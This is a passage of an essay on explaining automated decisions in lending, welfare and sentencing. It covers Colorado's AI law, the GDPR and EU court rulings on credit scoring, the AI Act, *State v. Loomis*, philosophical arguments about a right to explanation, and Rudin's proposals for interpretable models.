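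That month, the Federal Reserve also warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies and lead to unfair lending, PYMNTS reports. An applicant could receive an accurate notice that gave "rental history" as a reason and still not learn that it had acted as a proxy.

### Colorado's right to see the data

From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show refused applicants all the data that the AI used and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's Department of Law has adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection, and that set out when a company can decline a request for human review (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*).

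Seeing the data can help an applicant when a list of reasons does not. Suppose the applicant with 72 points has a much longer credit history than her file shows, and the correct figure would earn her 48 points instead of 18. Her total would rise to 102, and the lender would approve her. If the lender chose its reasons by comparing her with people just above the pass mark, the notice would list her credit history, and she might check it. If it compared her with all applicants, the notice would list missed payments and card use, and she would have no reason to check her credit history. In Colorado she could find the mistake either way, even if the model was a black box, but she would then need the lender to rerun the model to learn whether the mistake had changed the decision.

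### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Under Article 15, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions a right to an explanation only in Recital 71, which is not binding, so legal scholars argued for years about whether such a right existed.

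A dispute involving the German credit agency SCHUFA concerned what counts as a "decision". After a bank refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions. If that were right, she could not get an explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how the score had been calculated and SCHUFA had not made a decision.

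In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives the score a determining role in granting credit. A lender could still argue that its loan officers weigh the score against other evidence. A court might then want to know how often their decisions depart from the score.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and trade secrets

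In a case about a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month, the court explained what a company has to tell people. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes how an Austrian operator turned down a customer, known as CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment.

On February 27, 2025, the court ruled that the company had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor an account of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is much like a counterfactual explanation.

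The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful to the model. A surrogate that matched the model's output by using different features would not describe what the company had done. The court did not require a readable model, and publishing one is not automatically sufficient. A short scorecard with CK's own points filled in would probably be enough, because she could see how each fact counted. If the model consisted of 500 decision trees, the company would have to find another way to explain that to her.

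The judgment leaves companies a lot of choice about which true explanation to give. A company could argue that a counterfactual, or Shapley values calculated against any reference person, would describe how it used someone's data.

The court was stricter about secrecy. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person can see. A country also can't have a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A vendor can still keep its formula from the public.

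### The credit directive and the AI Act

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 20, 2026, gives European borrowers further rights when a lender's assessment of them involves automated processing of personal data. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, human intervention and a review of the decision. A lender can't avoid these duties by having an officer approve each result, because the processing only has to be "involved" in the assessment.

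Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the system and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Article 86 requires less than the Dun & Bradstreet judgment does, since a bank could describe the part the model played without showing how it used each fact.

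The high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act include models that evaluate creditworthiness, models that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits, and some models that assess the risk of reoffending. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a customer whose account a bank's fraud model has frozen may have no right under Article 86, though she may still have one under the GDPR if the freeze was fully automatic. The benefits category has no such exception, so a welfare model such as Amsterdam's Smart Check could still count as high-risk.

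In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties for systems in Annex III now apply from December 2, 2027. The postponed duties include technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight, so a bank that buys a model may have to wait longer for the information it needs to explain a decision.

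The delay's effect on Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a separate chapter of the Act, so a refused borrower could argue that it already applies. The bank could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the rules for classifying them take effect. In the meantime, she can rely on the credit directive and the GDPR. The delay matters more to people whose cases those laws don't cover, such as a benefit claimant when an official makes the final decision.

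### Public bodies

Under a 2016 French law, a public body that uses an algorithm in a decision about someone must tell that person, if they ask, how far the algorithm contributed and which data it used. It must also give them the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to their case. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the law also covers algorithms that only assist an official. It has exclusions, including one for national security.

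In 2018, France's Constitutional Council barred public bodies from basing a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without their control and approval. Officials must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form she can understand, how the algorithm handled her case. A public body could hardly do that with a black box unless it had a far better explanation method than those in use.

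The United States has no comparable federal statute, but public bodies must give people due process before taking away their liberty or property. In Houston, teachers could lose their jobs partly because of scores that a private company calculated with a secret formula. In 2017, a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge accepted that the company could keep its formula secret, but held that if secrecy made a fair process impossible, the remedy was for the school district to stop using the scores in dismissals. The district settled before trial.

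### *State v. Loomis* and what followed

A year earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had been more willing to accept a secret formula. Eric Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of the COMPAS scores used to sentence him because the weights were secret. The court rejected this argument, reasoning that he could compare the questions and answers with his own record, and that the sentencing judge had other reasons and would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account, but the court allowed it to do so because this made the predictions more accurate.

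The court did limit how Wisconsin judges can use COMPAS scores. A judge can't use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can safely remain in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that would support the sentence on their own. Any pre-sentence report containing a score must warn that the formula is secret and that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS overrates the risk of minority offenders.

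A judge can't tell from these warnings how much to discount the score. The court also treated checking the inputs as a substitute for checking the calculation, though Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner, could not tell from the inputs alone whether the error on his form mattered. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result in Loomis's case, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. *Loomis* requires only a statement of the tool's limits, not a readable model or a faithful explanation of the score.

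The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, so *Loomis* remains the law in Wisconsin but does not bind other states. The same year, the Kansas Court of Appeals ruled in *State v. Walls* that a defendant should have been able to see the completed risk assessment that a judge had used to set his probation conditions, which is about as much disclosure as Loomis had already received.

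A 2019 Idaho law on the tools that courts use before trial goes much further. The public can inspect the data and documents behind these tools, and defendants can review all the calculations for their own scores. Developers and users cannot rely on trade secrecy to withhold evidence in a criminal case. The law does not require a readable model, so a developer could publish a formula too complicated for anyone to follow, but a defendant's expert could at least run it with the correct answers.

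### Do the explanations serve their purpose?

The European court linked explanations to the ability to challenge a decision, but research from 2026 suggests that common explanation methods often don't give people that ability. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a counterfactual rarely proves a particular decision wrong, so a company could provide one, as the court suggested, and still leave CK unable to show that its decision about her was mistaken.

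They also argue that Europeans already have some legal rights to stronger evidence. This is clearest when the inputs are wrong, because the GDPR lets a person obtain a copy of her data and have mistakes corrected. Her right to give her point of view could help her present facts that the model left out. It is less clear whether any rule would require a bank to tell her that equally good models gave different results for her, especially if the bank had trained only one.

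SmarterArticles describes two other papers from 2026, both pessimistic. A systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most research meant to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so. The legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". That seems too harsh to apply to every explanation, because a borrower who sees her points on a scorecard can repeat the calculation. It fits better when a bank sends her a few SHAP values without the reference group, because she can't check them.

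American notices have a similar weakness. Congress wanted them to help people find mistakes, but a lender could give accurate reasons under Regulation B without mentioning the incorrect entry, as the 2026 credit example by Shanklin and colleagues shows.

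## Is a person owed reasons even when the black box is more accurate?

Institutions that punish people or accuse them of fraud have a strong duty to give reasons, even at some cost in accuracy. The case is weaker for lenders. Some arguments for giving reasons support using readable models, but others require only a true account of the rules, and one counts against any decision based on statistics.

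### What one percentage point means

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year. A readable model gets 79,000 of them right and a black box gets 80,000 right:

| | Readable model | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly accepted | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| All mistakes | 21,000 | 20,000 |

In this example, the readable model makes 1,000 more mistakes than the black box, but the black box refuses 1,000 more people who would have repaid. The difference in mistakes is also a net figure. The models might disagree about 5,000 people, with the black box right about 3,000 of them and the readable model right about the other 2,000.

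Reasons can make up for some lost accuracy if they help people appeal. The interpretable model would match the black box's accuracy if appeals reversed 1,000 more wrongful refusals for it than for the black box. That is about 11 percent of the interpretable model's 9,000 wrongful refusals, and nobody has shown that reasons have so large an effect. Appeals would not correct the 12,000 wrongful acceptances, because the people accepted have no reason to appeal.

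### The argument from accuracy

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood. Surgeons had a plausible explanation for why radical mastectomy should work, that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed it was false. Some ethicists conclude that careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation, and that a hospital harms patients if it chooses a less accurate model because people can understand how it works.

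They would also rely on testing to prevent mistakes like the asthma rule. A model that rates asthmatics with pneumonia as low risk correctly predicts who will die under standard care, but it becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care. Testing it for that use might have required sending some asthmatics home, whereas reading the rule revealed the danger without putting anyone at risk.

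Aspirin is also a poor analogy for a black box. Doctors didn't know how the drug worked, but anyone could understand their rule for using it, which was to give it for pain. The three-rule list for predicting reoffending is similar. It doesn't explain why people reoffend, but anyone can see how it reaches a prediction. A doctor's unspoken hunch that a treatment will suit an unusual patient is much more like a black box.

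The argument is even weaker outside medicine. A patient usually shares her doctor's goals and can refuse the drug, but a defendant can't refuse a prison sentence, which may protect other people at his expense. Researchers can compare treated and untreated patients, but a lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has weaker evidence of its own accuracy. Many people also think that punishment, unlike medical treatment, is legitimate only if the person had a fair chance to learn the rules and obey them.

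Accuracy still matters a great deal in court. If an interpretable model produces more false positives than a black box, more harmless people stay in prison, and an explanation is little comfort to them unless it helps them get released.

### The right to know the rules

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a complicated proprietary model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers lost their jobs and could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

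In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people in this position lack "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules, plan their lives around them and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. She thinks people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions they can't realistically avoid. For this to be a right, explanations must protect an important interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that can be justified to each person affected.

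One alternative is to give people evidence without an explanation. Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, realised this might be discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it. They would also need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

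A right to reasons does not always require a readable model. An institution could use a complicated model and explain its decisions through simpler, general rules, with free experts to help people use them. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices that said "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. Someone who could look at their file would have helped them more than a description of the algorithm.

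When the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply with the rules. When an institution distributes benefits, she allows rougher explanations, as long as they leave people equally well placed to compete. Lending is hard to classify because a loan looks like a benefit, but she treats credit as an entitlement when she discusses US law.

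Vredenburgh's compromise works only if the simpler rules are accurate enough to act on. An applicant who relied on a summary like the one in the two-factor loan example might give up on a loan she could have had. Vredenburgh describes explanation techniques as possible and cheap, but it is much harder to know whether an explanation is true for a particular person than to produce one. A readable model is a safer way to respect the right she defends.

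Some philosophers doubt that people have a right to an explanation. Elanor Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that automated systems may be unable to provide the kind of explanation people want, and would judge these systems by their outcomes instead. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations are sometimes important but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

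The objection that explanations are unfeasible is weak for a scorecard, because the lender can print the calculation. Auditing outcomes is essential, since it exposed biases in Amsterdam's readable model that nobody could have found by reading it. But an applicant can't learn from an audit of average outcomes whether the lender has recorded her debts correctly.

Courts and benefit offices have a further reason to be open because they exercise public power. Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it. This requires openness to the public as well as to the person affected, so a private letter of reasons would not be enough.

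### The duty to consider the facts

A prisoner in Louisiana who fully understood his TIGER score could still complain that nobody had considered his efforts to rehabilitate himself. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) can explain this complaint. In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, they argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. Some of the duties concern how accurate the evidence is, whether the decision-maker ignores relevant facts, and whether she relies on facts it would be wrong to use. Others concern how she acts on the evidence. An opaque model makes it hard to know whether she has met these duties.

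But these duties do not always favour the simplest model. A black box with 500 features may use more information about a person than a card with five. A 60-year-old could reasonably object that the RiskSLIM card for Kentucky leaves out his age, even if the card is easy to read. He would get better treatment from an additive model with more features, or from an official who has the time and authority to consider what the card omits.

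### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think this attitude overestimates how well people can explain themselves. A loan officer may be influenced in the first few seconds by an applicant's clothes and then sincerely give her income as the reason. We accept a few sentences from him about the factor he thinks mattered most, without asking how his brain produced the decision.

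Zerilli and colleagues support some kind of right to an explanation of automated decisions. They want explanations like the ones people give each other, which refer to beliefs and goals rather than internal mechanisms. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the "intentional stance". For example, we might say that a chess computer moved its queen because it "wanted" to avoid losing the piece.

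Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the control system of a Boeing 737 Max, and the system pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply would not have told them this. The engineers could also change the design, which nobody can do with a loan officer's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes us more responsible for what algorithms do, and so gives us a reason to demand more transparency from algorithms than from people.

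Their second argument is that some black boxes may have no explanation in terms of beliefs. A neural network that recognises dogs may rely on a complicated product of pixel values that doesn't correspond to any human concept. This is less of a problem in lending, where features such as income have ordinary meanings, though a model can still combine hundreds of them in ways nobody can put into words.

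Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, defends human reasons because people who give a reason often then try to live up to it. If a loan officer says she refused someone because of his debts, she may feel bound to refuse the next applicant with the same debts. A SHAP chart explaining a model's decision has no such effect on the model's later decisions.

Even if people and machines were equally opaque, it could still be right to demand more transparent machines. Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects an argument he attributes to Zerilli and his co-authors, one premise of which is that equal opacity would make such demands mistaken. If loan officers and black boxes are both opaque, it makes sense to improve whichever is easier to improve. Scale also matters, because a faulty model can repeat the same mistake across 100,000 decisions,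 while a prejudiced officer affects the people she sees, and an applicant can try another branch.

Still, the case for a higher standard does not by itself justify interpretable models. A developer can describe a black box's design, data and tests in detail, as Günther and Kasirzadeh want, without telling an applicant why it rejected her.

### Judging a person by statistics

Suppose Mrs. Smith is driving home at night when a taxi weaves towards her. She swerves, hits a parked car and breaks both legs. She couldn't see the taxi's colour, but the town has only two taxi companies, Red Cab and Green Cab, and Red Cab owns six of every ten taxis. It is therefore 60 percent likely that a Red Cab driver caused the accident. Most people think a court should not make Red Cab pay on this evidence alone, even though it seems to meet the usual standard in a civil case, that a claim is more likely true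 than not.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, uses this case to ask what bare statistics lack. Her answer, as summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that a correct verdict should not be just luck. In his review of later explanations, Lewis Ross describes her view as being that bare statistics lack the right causal connection to the truth. A witness who saw a red taxi would normally say so because the taxi was red, whereas Red Cab would own 60 percent of the taxis whichever company's driver caused the accident.

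This objection applies to a readable score as much as to a black box. The CORELS list flags a 22-year-old man with two prior offences because many people like him were arrested again. He can check the rule and his record, but the prediction still comes from what other people did. Greater accuracy doesn't remove the objection, just as Red Cab's market share would still not show who was driving if it owned 95 percent of the taxis.

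The objection to judging a person by what others did is strongest against findings of guilt. A fraud score can justify checking someone's bank statements for evidence of what she did, but not declaring her a fraudster. The objection is weaker against a lender, who accuses nobody and has to predict a future event. A judge setting bail also has to consider the future, but jailing someone because of what others did is much harder to justify than refusing a loan.

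### Should institutions predict people's futures at all?

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan question the practice of basing decisions about people on predictions of what they will do. Huang and Grote cite their work for the point that the burden of proof about a model's reliability falls on developers and institutions, not on the people it is used to judge.

Several problems with prediction affect interpretable and black-box models alike. Arrest records measure policing as well as crime. A prediction may also fail to show what would help. If a model correctly predicts that a defendant will miss his court date, the judge still does not know whether to jail him or arrange a ride to court. Even the best models are often wrong about individuals, and showing their reasons more clearly would not change that.

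An institution could instead decide by need or past conduct, or hold a lottery among people who qualify. Vredenburgh suggests that the best response to some complaints is to reduce the scarcity that makes a decision so important. A city with enough places on a training course would not have to predict who would benefit most.

An institution that gives up its model often still makes predictions, though, but less openly. Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers pick out applicants who looked suspicious to them. A lender that didn't estimate whether borrowers would repay would soon run out of money. The case against prediction is most convincing when an institution can do something useful without it, such as offering everyone a lift to court or checking benefit claims at random.

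### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin suggests two policies. The first would bar an institution from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She suggests selling a black box in such a case could count as false advertising. The second, weaker policy would let organisations introduce black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

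Under both proposals, the organisation offering the black box would have to look for an interpretable alternative. It knows the data but has a reason to search badly. A vendor could try only a weak method such as CART and announce that no interpretable model was good enough. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to encourage more careful work, but critics need data to show that a better model exists. A regulator could keep some past cases secret and use them to test models submitted by outside researchers. Rudin also suggests paying a lump sum for an interpretable model and releasing it to the public, which would give academics and charities a reason to take part.

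"Equally accurate" also needs a definition. Suppose a test puts the black box ahead by 0.5 percentage points, give or take 0.4. The true gap could be from 0.1 to 0.9 points. If the regulator treats any gap below 1 point as equal, it can bar the black box. If it allows only 0.5 points, the test is inconclusive. A regulator should therefore choose its tolerance before anyone sees the results. It should also set limits on false positives and on differences between groups, because two models with the same overall accuracy can harm different people. Finally, it has to define "interpretable", or a vendor could submit a model with 115 maps as interpretable.

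The first proposal barely addresses gaps that are small but real. Read literally, it would allow a black box that was more accurate by a tenth of a percentage point, or 100 people in 100,000. A vendor could argue that even a lead as small as XGBoost's in Kentucky exempted its model from the ban. If the regulator closed this loophole with a 1-point tolerance, it would accept up to 1,000 extra mistakes per 100,000 people in return for reasons that people can check. It would then have to defend that exchange openly, and whether the exchange is justified might differ between sentencing and credit cards.

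The second proposal would reveal the size of the accuracy gap but leave the choice of model to the buyer. A lender gains from each extra loan that is repaid, while refused applicants bear much of the harm from opacity, so the lender may choose the black box for a very small gain in accuracy. A public report would at least let a regulator or a court ask whether that gain was worth the harm. Rudin warns that applying the first proposal too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help. The reporting rule carries less of that risk, because a company with a much better black box could still sell it.
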